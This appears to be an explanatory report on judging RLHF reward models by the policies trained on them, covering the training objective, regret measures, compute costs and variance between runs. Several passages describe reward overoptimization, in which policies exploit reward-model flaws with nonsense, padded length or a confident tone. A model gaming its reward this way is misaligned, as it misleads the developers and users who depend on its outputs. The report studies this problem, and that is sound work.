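# Evaluating reward models by training policies on them: cost, variance and dependence on the optimizer

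## What does it mean to judge a reward model by the policy trained on it?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement. They cannot ask a person to grade every response produced during training, so they collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade the responses. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

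This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The method suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as a clear explanation or the right tone. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can train on the result of that check instead of using a reward model. Otherwise they depend on the reward model's scores, which Lambert describes as "at best a proxy objective".

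The most direct way to find out how good a proxy a reward model is is to train a policy on it and examine the resulting policy. This report calls this method policy-training evaluation.

### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

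P(A preferred to B | x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)]

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible under this formula. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the reward models for their own experiments in *RewardBench 2* this way. Since the formula uses only gaps, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a score of 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a score of 3 from another.

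Training the policy then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected score of the policy's responses y. In the second, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, and the KL divergence measures how far the distribution of π has moved from that of π₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is to keep the policy from moving too far from π₀. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) says that language models trained without such a penalty often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

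This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states in one line:

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 1, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds by 2.7. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. Real training runs need not change the policy this much. In one set of experiments, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, found that the change in a policy's behaviour levelled off at about half of what the formula implies. The formula is still a good guide to the direction of the change. Because the score and β appear only as a ratio, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two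 reward models can therefore rank all responses identically and still lead to different policies at the same β.

### The evaluation as an experiment

To judge reward models this way, an evaluator trains one policy on each candidate reward model, keeping the starting policy, the prompts and the optimizer (the training algorithm and all its settings) the same. The evaluator then measures every policy by the true reward, a standard independent of all the candidates.

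Malik and colleagues did this with 17 reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had so far learned only by imitating example answers. The runs used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that makes responses with above-baseline scores more probable, with one fixed mixture of prompts and β set to 0.05. The final measure was the average result on nine benchmark tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1. A sister model trained on the same preference data through direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, averaged 60.3, and the best PPO policy beat it. The reported score comes from the best intermediate checkpoint of training, so the experimenters in effect used the true reward to choose the length of each run afterwards. Someone who has to decide when to stop without knowing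 the true reward may do worse.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write the training step as a function that takes a starting policy, a reward model and a set of prompts and returns a policy. With the remaining inputs spelled out, the evaluation looks like this:

result = J(π), where π = Train(r, a, h, π₀, s)

J is the average true reward of the trained policy's responses. It depends on the reward model r, the training algorithm a, the settings h (including the prompts), the starting policy π₀ and the random seed s. Someone choosing between reward models only wants to know the effect of r, but the experiment gives a single number that is affected by all five.

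Holding the other four constant makes a comparison fair but does not make its result general. If reward model A beats reward model B with the same starting policy, A didn't win because it had a better policy to work with. But A may happen to suit that policy, and B might win with a different one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models through PPO and through best-of-N sampling, which involves no training and keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. It argues that, because the policy model stays fixed, the resulting ranking "directly reflects the reward models' ability", but a fixed policy doesn't justify that conclusion. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is more careful about an experiment of the same design, stating that its results hold for the base model and learning algorithm used.

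Using the same seed for two reward models matches the randomness in their training runs only until the first update. After that, the two policies differ and sample different responses, so chance affects each run differently.

### Where the true reward comes from

For most of the goals that people use RLHF for, nobody has a formula for the true reward. Evaluators have three substitutes.

Human votes on a trained policy's answers come closest to measuring what RLHF is meant to achieve. Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models using one starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts and had every reward model score them. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring response, as the preferred one, with a rejected response at a randomly chosen rank, which was the same for every reward model. They then used DPO to train one policy on each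 set of pairs and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. After 12,190 votes, the policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a 95% interval of about ten points either way. On the site's Elo-style scale, a 44-point gap means the best policy would beat the worst in roughly 56% of votes. The starting policy was rated 1178, and four of the nine trained policies were rated slightly below it, though within the margin of error.

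Votes measure what people prefer, but people may not prefer the better output. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which human evaluators, with no time limit, missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Votes are also slow to gather, and each new policy needs new ones, so many teams use a language model as the judge. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) is typical of current practice. It uses several reward models to guide DPO on the same 7-billion-parameter model and compares the results on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks in which a language model picks the winner.

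*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used both human annotators and model judges to compare a trained policy with its untrained base. By majority vote, the humans gave the trained policy 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, with the rest ties. Four model judges individually gave it between 56.7% and 62.0% wins, and their majority vote gave it 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses. Both groups preferred the trained policy, but which group saw the larger improvement depends on how ties are treated. The models gave it more wins, while the humans gave it a higher ratio of wins to losses, close to six to one against just under five to one. The test was small and the annotators were not experts, so the exact figures carry little weight, but they do show that win rates from different judges are not just more or less noisy measurements of the same quantity.

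If a policy's answers can be checked, scoring them doesn't depend on taste. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs the policy's code against tests. It gets the same result each time and costs almost nothing to run. Most of the evidence in the experiment by Malik and colleagues comes from such checks. But as Frick and colleagues point out, a correct answer is not necessarily a preferred one, and a policy can improve at mathematics while becoming tiresome to talk to. Developers could also train directly on the checker in these areas, so checkable answers test a reward model where it is least needed.

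The remaining substitute is a "gold" reward model, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to avoid the cost of human labels. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained policies on the smaller models. Because the gold model can score any response at any time, they could track the true reward throughout training. It rose and later fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. That later stage is overoptimization, and detecting it with human votes would have required new votes at every checkpoint.

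Scoring policies with a gold model cannot reveal differences between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their set-up, and add that reward models tend to correlate with one another, so results may not carry over to human judges. The concern applies with some force to Wen and colleagues, who built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. This yields 90 pairs of gold and candidate models from only ten models. The models in each pair are also closely related, and any error they share will go undetected.

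### Policy regret and the normalised drop ratio

Raw true reward is hard to interpret alone. If a policy gains three points, was the reward model poor, or was there little to gain? Policy regret answers this by comparison. It is the true reward lost by training on the reward model instead of on the true reward itself. Wen and colleagues first define it in an ideal form: take the best true reward that any policy could reach within a given KL divergence from the start, subtract what the trained policy reached, and divide by the distance between the best and the worst policy within that limit. Nobody can compute this for a language model, because nobody has the best policy. They therefore propose a practical estimate, the normalised drop ratio:

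NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

Here π comes from training on the candidate reward model and π* from training on the true reward, with the same starting policy and settings. (The sentence below the formula in the paper swaps the two, but only this reading makes sense.) The name is a little misleading, since a high value is good. A value of 1 means that training on the candidate worked as well as training on the true reward, 0 means that it didn't improve the policy, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse.

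In an invented example, the true reward is the share of mathematics problems solved, and the starting policy solves 40%. Training directly on the answer checker raises the share solved to 60%. Training on reward model A raises it to 55%, so A has a ratio of 15/20 = 0.75 and a regret of 5 percentage points. Training on reward model B lowers it to 37%, so B has a ratio of −3/20 = −0.15 and a regret of 23 percentage points.

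The division removes the units and the zero point, as is needed when the true reward is itself a Bradley-Terry score with no natural zero. It also makes the ratio sensitive to measurement error when training yields only a small gain. If π* had reached only 42%, an error of one percentage point in measuring J(π) would move the ratio by 0.5 instead of 0.05. The ratio can also exceed 1, because π* comes from a separate training run whose result varies by chance.

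The reference policy π* also helps distinguish a bad reward model from bad policy optimization. Wen and colleagues object to judging a reward model by its policy alone because either problem can produce a bad policy. If π* is also bad, that suggests the optimizer is at fault. This correction is only partial, because the optimizer may affect the two runs differently. Longer training may keep improving π* after overoptimization has begun to damage π, which lowers the ratio although neither reward has changed. The ratio isn't available with human votes, since voters can't score every response during training. The Arena experiment therefore had no π* and could compare its nine policies only with one another and with the starting policy.

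### Why accuracy on held-out labels is not the final test

A simpler way to evaluate a reward model than training a policy on it is to set aside some labelled pairs before fitting the model, then count how many it puts in the right order. Measuring this ranking accuracy requires no policy and no training run. However, Malik and colleagues, whose own benchmark measures accuracy, conclude that a good score is a prerequisite for successful RLHF but does not guarantee it.

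The main reason is that training changes which responses matter. The labelled pairs contain responses that existing models wrote, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, whether or not the labels covered it. Suppose, as a toy case, that the starting policy writes one kind of worthless response once in a thousand times, and that the reward model gives it one point more than it gives anything else. A held-out set drawn from this policy would contain such a response in about one pair in 500, so the flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Under the exact solution with β = 0.1, however, the odds of the worthless response rise from 1 to 999 to about 22 to 1, and the optimal policy produces it 96% of the time. In a real run, training can reinforce the response only after the policy samples it, but this offers little protection. Wang and colleagues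 draw 512 responses at each training step, so the response would appear about every second step.

In a more realistic example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better among the labelled responses, so a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy will then keep lengthening its answers after extra length stops improving them. More generally, Casper and colleagues write that reward models are usually "inaccurate off-distribution, which is precisely where the policy will learn to go".

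Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, even though training depends on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers fit the reward model to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch may leave them with a suboptimal policy. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models to learn how strong a preference is as well as its direction. In simulated control tasks, these reward models were hardly more accurate than ordinary ones, with differences mostly inside the confidence intervals, but policies trained on them with the same PPO settings performed better. The suggested explanation is a better-shaped reward, but this is a hypothesis that can't be tested with the accuracy figures.

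### The difficulty with the direct test

Judging reward models partly by the policies they produce is now common advice, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) repeats it as something the field already knows. The classic criticism of this practice comes from Casper and colleagues' survey of open problems in RLHF. Developers use a reward model when they do not know the true reward function, so they usually cannot compare the two directly. Instead, they train a policy on the reward model and examine what the policy writes. The result then depends on policy optimization, which the survey calls "inherently expensive and noisy". Casper and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how well the result would hold up under a different algorithm, network architecture, amount of computation or other settings.

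The survey also raises a problem that more computing power would not fix. Human approval provides both the training signal and the final evaluation, so errors in the two are correlated. If raters like a confident tone, the reward model learns to reward it, the policy learns to use it, and the raters who judge the policy approve.

Casper and colleagues classify the evaluation problem as "tractable", meaning that better methods could solve it within RLHF. They leave open which choices in policy optimization matter most for an accurate evaluation. Three years later, Wang and colleagues still describe teams that repair a reward model and find out only after a reinforcement-learning run whether the repair worked.

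## What does such an evaluation cost?

Researchers measure training compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Published figures for a single reinforcement-learning run on a language model range from about 14 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The amount of text the policy generates during training affects the figure at least as much as the policy's size does.

### Where the time goes in one training step

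Reinforcement learning trains a policy in repeated steps. *RPEG* (2026) counts six model operations in each step of PPO. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, a frozen copy of the starting policy supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and a value model predicts the score still to come at each point in a response, which gives PPO its baseline. The algorithm then updates both the policy and the value model. GRPO, a common alternative, has no value model and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt, which leaves four operations. RLOO, which Wang and colleagues used in most of their runs, needs the same four.

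Generation is usually the slowest part. A policy writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, whereas a reward model can read a finished response in one pass (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). The processor also has to reload the policy's weights from memory repeatedly as the response grows, which leaves much of its capacity idle. In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured GPU utilization below 40% during generation. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68% of the time in RLHF with all four models.

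The share of training time spent generating responses grows with response length. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. With limits of 32,000 or more, it took over 95%. The effect of model size is less regular. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which only some are active for any given token. In a short first stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. Once both models wrote long chains of reasoning, it took 81% and 87%, respectively.

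The longest responses in a batch can affect training time more than the average length does. In that later stage, the larger model's responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time, since the update had to wait for them. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used PPO on a 4-billion-parameter policy with a similar average, about 3,800 tokens, but a limit of 5,120. Generation there took 181 seconds of a 582-second step, or 31%. Updating the policy took 160 seconds and updating the value model took 151. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the lower limit probably explains much of the difference in the share of time spent on generation. Wang and colleagues stopped responses at 1,024 tokens, which reduces the compute each run needs but tests a reward model only on fairly short answers.

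In both the Cantonese project and *Unlocking the Critic*, a program checked the answers, so scoring took almost no compute. Evaluating a reward model requires running it, and it may be much larger than the policy. *Unlocking the Critic* uses the usual approximation that processing a text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token and training on it takes about six. The largest reward model that Frick and colleagues tested has 340 billion parameters. Scoring a batch of responses with it therefore takes about 14 times as much arithmetic as updating an 8-billion-parameter policy on the same batch.

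Scoring can add noticeably to training time at ordinary model sizes too. Yan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reward model on one of their eight GPUs. When it started processing responses before the policy had finished generating them, total training time fell by about a sixth for a 7-billion-parameter policy and by nearly a quarter for a 3-billion-parameter policy.

### Memory

All these models have to stay in memory during the run or be moved in and out of it. *Unlocking the Critic* counts 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training, which covers the weights, their gradients and the running averages that the update rule keeps. A frozen model needs only 2 bytes per parameter. For PPO with four models of 8 billion parameters each, the policy and the value model take 128 GB each, and the two frozen models take 16 GB each. The total is 288 GB, more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold,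 before counting the working memory for the text. Without the value model, the total is 160 GB. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion adds 124 GB, so a large candidate may need a bigger machine even when the policy is small.

Some ways to reduce these costs change the optimizer. For example, the policy and the value model can share most of their weights, but *RPEG* does not treat this setup as interchangeable with keeping them separate. Generation can also run ahead of the updates, so that the algorithm learns from responses that a slightly older policy wrote. Yan and colleagues found that this can slow learning and lower the quality of the final policy. An evaluator who uses such a shortcut has to use it for every candidate reward model, and the result then applies to that version of the optimizer.

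### Accounts in GPU-hours

Wang and colleagues give an unusually complete account of their compute use for a project about reward models. Their reported runs used about 2,950 GPU-hours. The main experiment took 770 of these for 54 runs of 200 steps each on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, or 14.3 per run. Two other batches of 21 runs, with the same number of steps, took 290 GPU-hours each, or a similar 13.8 per run. A batch of 18 runs of 400 steps took 460 GPU-hours, or 25.6 per run, a little under twice as much. With four GPUs per run, 200 steps take about three and a half hours.

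The figure of 14 GPU-hours is low partly because each run continued from a policy that had already trained for 600 steps. At the same rate, those steps would have taken about 43 GPU-hours per starting policy. The figure also excludes preliminary, failed and discarded runs. With those included, the project used about 3,450 GPU-hours, roughly a sixth more than the reported runs alone.

The same paper says that a run "costs hundreds of GPU-hours" but gives no source. Its own runs took far fewer, but reports from other teams make the claim plausible for somewhat larger policies. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) gives running times that work out to 160 GPU-hours for a 2-billion-parameter policy and 320 for a 7-billion-parameter policy. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025)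 used far more, over 400,000 GPU-hours, to compare training recipes.

| Account | Policy (parameters) | GPUs | Length of run | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 4 A100 | 200 steps | 14 |
| *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* | 2 billion | 4 H100 | 3 passes through the data | 160 |
| *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* | 7 billion | 4 H100 | 3 passes through the data | 320 |
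| *Unlocking the Critic* | 4 billion | 8 A100 | 300 steps | 388 |
| Yan and colleagues | 7 billion | 8 H200 | about 600 steps | about 570 |
| Yan and colleagues | 3 billion | 8 A100 | about 1,000 steps | about 1,730 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, later stage | 30 billion, partly active | 16 | 300 steps | 1,223 |
| Khatri and colleagues, first comparisons | 8 billion | GB200 | varies | 3,500 to 4,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 8 billion | GB200 | 7,400 steps | 100,000 |

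These figures are not directly comparable. A GB200 does much more computation in an hour than an A100, and the runs in *Unlocking the Critic*, *CantoneseLLM v2* and Khatri and colleagues' study trained on checkable answers, so they include no scoring by a reward model. A step in *Unlocking the Critic* takes about 18 times as much GPU time as a step in Wang and colleagues' runs, although the policy is only a little over twice the size, mainly because each step processes about 3.9 million tokens, against roughly a quarter of a million. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the smaller policy took more GPU time than the larger one because it trained for more steps on older GPUs.

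Some of the compute is also wasted. With better scheduling, Yan and colleagues cut their two runs to about 310 and 690 GPU-hours, and the reward rose along nearly the same curve as before.

Khatri and colleagues made their runs so long because they found that a recipe that looks better with little compute can turn out worse with a lot. They cite 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open reasoning model from 2025. If a developer intends to train on that scale, a 14-GPU-hour evaluation optimizes against the reward model far less than the actual training will.

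### How the costs multiply

A team that compares five reward models, using five random seeds at each of three values of the KL coefficient β, needs 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 runs. If each run takes 14 GPU-hours, the total is 1,050 GPU-hours, or about five and a half days on a machine with eight GPUs. If each run takes 300 GPU-hours, an illustrative figure, the total is 22,500 GPU-hours, or about 117 days on the same machine. Whether five seeds are enough depends on how much the results vary between runs.

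To report the normalised drop ratio, the team also has to train policies on the true reward, one for each seed and each value of β. This adds 15 runs and brings the totals to 1,260 and 27,000 GPU-hours. A second starting policy would double both totals.

Failed runs, pilots and control experiments can add a lot to the total compute. Reinforcement learning in *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours for successful runs and 775 for failed ones, while all the other training stages together took 327. In the project on explaining human decisions, the pilot and control experiments used about 2,500 GPU-hours, several times as much as the main runs.

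How much work must be repeated for each reward model depends on the optimizer. With PPO, RLOO and GRPO, each policy has to generate its own responses throughout training. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, one set of responses from the starting policy served every reward model, so only the scoring and the DPO training grew with the number of reward models. This saves computation, but the reward model that does best under DPO may not be the one that does best under PPO.

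The comparison takes 22,500 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what Khatri and colleagues used for their longest run. A large developer could afford that for a reward model it plans to use in a major product, but it isn't feasible for a university group with one eight-GPU machine.

### Human judges and slow feedback

The trained policies still have to be judged. When a program can check their answers, most of the compute goes into generating them. In the project on explaining human decisions, running the reinforcement-learning checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model through the whole dataset took about 30 hours on one A100, roughly a tenth of the GPU-hours used to train it.

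Human judgement also takes time. Frick and colleagues, who limited their experiment to nine reward models because of the expense, collected their 12,190 votes over six days. Each vote compared two of twelve models (the nine trained policies and three unmodified models), so each policy took part in about 2,030 comparisons, the equivalent of half a day of the site's voting.

At the same rate and precision, the 75 policies in the example would need about 76,000 votes and 38 days. A team that only wanted the average for each reward model could collect fewer votes per policy. But the precision was already modest, at about ten rating points either way, and halving that margin takes about four times as many votes. Faster GPUs don't reduce the number of votes or the time needed to collect them. Recruiting more people to vote at once shortens the wait, but the team still needs the same number of votes,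 and has to pay for them if the raters are paid.

The wait limits how many reward models a team can try. If a team has one eight-GPU machine and trains five policies per reward model at a single value of β, runs of 300 GPU-hours occupy the machine for almost eight days per reward model, so the team can test about four a month. With ten such machines, training would take less than a day, but voting would take another two and a half days if people judged the policies at the rate Frick and colleagues achieved. With runs of 14 GPU-hours, training takes nine hours even on a single machine, so voting takes much longer than training.

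A team can't always shorten the development cycle by testing many candidate reward models at once, because the idea for the next repair often comes from seeing what the last one did to the policy. Frick and colleagues argue that this long cycle limits how good reward models can become.

Training a new reward model takes far less compute than testing it. Wang and colleagues used under 100 GPU-hours to train their reward models, including all the sampling and scoring, and about 2,950 for reinforcement learning. A team in that position can produce reward models much faster than it can test them. Wang and colleagues say that teams respond by evaluating most edits to a reward model on short runs, or not at all.

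## How much do results vary from one training run to the next?

Two policies trained on the same reward model with the same settings usually score differently. In published repeats of reinforcement learning on language models, the standard deviation between runs ranges from about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the task and the measure. Most of these estimates are rough because they come from only three runs. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, a team needs about 16 runs per reward model to reliably detect a true difference of 0.4 points.

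### Where the variation comes from

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In *WinDOM* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a model to find items on a screen, the policy-training seed controls which 8,000 prompts the run uses, their order, and the sampling of the policy's responses. In *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents, the seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of a small set of weights added for training.

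Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because GPUs can do the same arithmetic in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied one source of randomness at a time. GPU nondeterminism alone made repeated runs diverge, though less than random initial weights did.

Training the reward model also depends on a random seed. Running the same code on the same human comparisons with a new seed produces a reward model that gives slightly different scores, and a policy trained on it may turn out differently.

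The final measurement adds noise even if the policy stays the same, because the test set contains a limited number of questions, the policy samples its answers, and human or model judges don't always give the same answer the same verdict. *Let's Play Again* (2019) separated the variability of a single trained game-playing agent from the differences between agents trained with different seeds.

Suppose a team trains m reward models with the same recipe, trains n policies on each, and tests every policy with k answers to each of Q questions. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average score is

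σ_R²/m + σ_T²/(mn) + σ_A²/(mnQk) + σ_Q²/Q

| Term | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| σ_R²/m | reward models trained with the same recipe | more reward models |
| σ_T²/(mn) | policies trained on the same reward model | more policy runs |
| σ_A²/(mnQk) | answers to the same question, and inconsistent judging of them | more answers, questions or policy runs |
| σ_Q²/Q | the difficulty of the questions | only more questions |

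More policy runs don't reduce the question term, since every policy answers the same questions. If the team compares two reward models on the same test set, much of this term cancels, because a hard question tends to be hard for both policies. The rest comes from questions on which one policy gains more than the other. The formula does not include a judge's consistent preferences, such as one for long answers. Such a preference shifts every result in the same direction, and repetition doesn't remove it.

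### Noise in the final measurement

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested finished models repeatedly with different sampling seeds to measure the noise that comes from testing alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B solved an average of 28.7% of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points over ten tests. With so few problems, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 0.3 points over three tests.

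These figures also allow an estimate of the question term. If the model had a 28.7% chance of solving each AIME problem, its score would have a standard deviation of 8.3 points. The measured value, 4.8 points, is lower because the model almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others. Since 8.3² ≈ 4.8² + 6.7², using only 30 problems adds about 6.7 points of uncertainty about how well the model does on problems of this kind. Averaging 16 answers per problem would cut the 4.8 points to 1.2 but leave the 6.7 points unchanged.

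Noise this large can make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't. Open-RS is a set of three models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning, with reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them, the models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, and none of the gains was statistically significant. The same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 also differed by up to 8% between five computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds, so an evaluator should test all the policies on the same hardware and software.

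Testing the same trained model repeatedly does not show how much the results would change if it were trained again. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports results for three evaluation seeds and states that repeating the training would have cost too much. The three results agree closely, but they all come from the same trained models. The Chatbot Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues also had only one policy per reward model. The intervals around its ratings cover only the randomness of the votes, and a different training seed could have changed a policy's rating by more than those intervals suggest.

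*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one supervised fine-tuning run, which involves no reinforcement learning, with three seeds. Results varied between runs by about twice the usual error bar for a finite test set. Answer sampling added nothing to this variation, because the model always chose its most probable next token during testing. The project had been reporting differences between training methods that were smaller than the variation between runs.

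### Repeated runs in games and control

Researchers who trained agents to play video games or control simulated robots met this problem earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so the example doesn't show how often such a difference would appear. For PPO on the same robot, they reported a mean score of 3,043, with a 95% interval from 1,920 to 4,165.

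Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They then drew small groups of runs at random to see what they would have reported with fewer runs. Published comparisons on this benchmark mostly used three or five runs, but they needed 50 to 100 to get a stable median score. Their larger sample also suggested that one published ranking of two algorithms was the wrong way round.

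The average score across training runs can be misleading. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 59 control tasks with 100 seeds per task. On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and most of the rest did well, so hardly any runs scored near the average.

Results probably vary less between runs for language models than for the agents in these experiments, which began with random weights and had to discover useful behaviour by chance. Policies in RLHF all start from the same competent model, and a KL penalty often keeps them close to it.

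### Repeated runs on language models

Most published repeats of language-model training use three seeds. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) repeats GRPO and VC-PPO, a variant of PPO, and averages accuracy over six benchmarks. *Contextual Candour* (2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to disclose the right amount of sensitive information to different users, and repeats the training with its full reward and with two versions that each omit one component. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three RLOO runs for an 8-billion-parameter agent. These runs are near-repeats, because one uses a different learning rate and the policies were saved at different training steps.

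| Study | Algorithm | Runs | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | GRPO | 3 | SD 0.40 points |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | VC-PPO | 3 | SD 0.43 points |
| *WinDOM* | GRPO | 3 | range of 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the benchmark |
| *DAGent* | GRPO and a variant | 3 each | SD below 1.6 points |
| *Contextual Candour*, full reward | GRPO | 3 | SD 1.78 points |
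| *Contextual Candour*, reduced rewards | GRPO | 3 each | SD 0.31 and 0.23 points |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | RLOO | 3 near-repeats | 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | RLOO | 6 | 0.68 to 0.71 on a standardized scale |

These figures include different amounts of measurement noise. *WinDOM* tested its policies without random sampling, so its spread comes from training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* attributes most of its variation on individual benchmarks to the small number of tasks. Averaging over benchmarks reduces the variation. The three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* differed by up to 2.3 points on a single benchmark, but by only 0.7 on the six-benchmark average.

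Even a spread of 0.4 points can affect a comparison. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, VC-PPO beat GRPO by 0.17 points in the first pair of runs and by an average of 0.89 points over three runs each. Comparing a single run of each algorithm could have given a lead anywhere from 0.17 to 1.73 points, depending on the runs chosen. Even the average lead of 0.89 points falls just short of significance at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test.

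Narrow measures of behaviour can vary much more. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies on two reward objectives, with three seeds each, and measured behavioural dependence, which relates to how faithful a policy's reasoning is. Runs on a single objective differed more from each other than the two objectives differed on average, and for one objective the sign of the effect depended on the seed. An evaluator who had trained only once on each objective could have attributed a chance difference to the reward.

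The spread may also depend on the reward. In *Contextual Candour*, it was almost eight times as large with the full reward as with one of the reduced rewards. With three runs per reward, a ratio at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time even if the true spreads were equal and the scores were normally distributed. It is also the most extreme of three possible ratios, so the finding is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the spread measured for one reward model holds for the others.

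Few of these studies use reward models learned from preferences. Wang and colleagues give the most relevant figure. They trained six policies with different seeds for 600 steps on one learned reward model, then measured the gap between its score and the score of two stronger reward models. The gap was 0.68 to 0.71 standard deviations in all six runs, so the policies exploited the reward model to almost the same extent. The policies' scores may have varied more than this, because the gap stays the same when a policy scores higher by the same amount on both measures. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) trained with GRPO on two learned reward models and repeated each configuration four times. Its plots average the four runs, which makes the comparison less noisy but doesn't show how much the runs varied.

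Policies trained on learned reward models could vary more than the table suggests. If a reward model overrates a rare kind of response, one run may sample it early and another late or never, and the true rewards of the two policies could then differ widely. The six policies of Wang and colleagues show no sign of this, but they were all trained on the same reward model from the same small starting policy.

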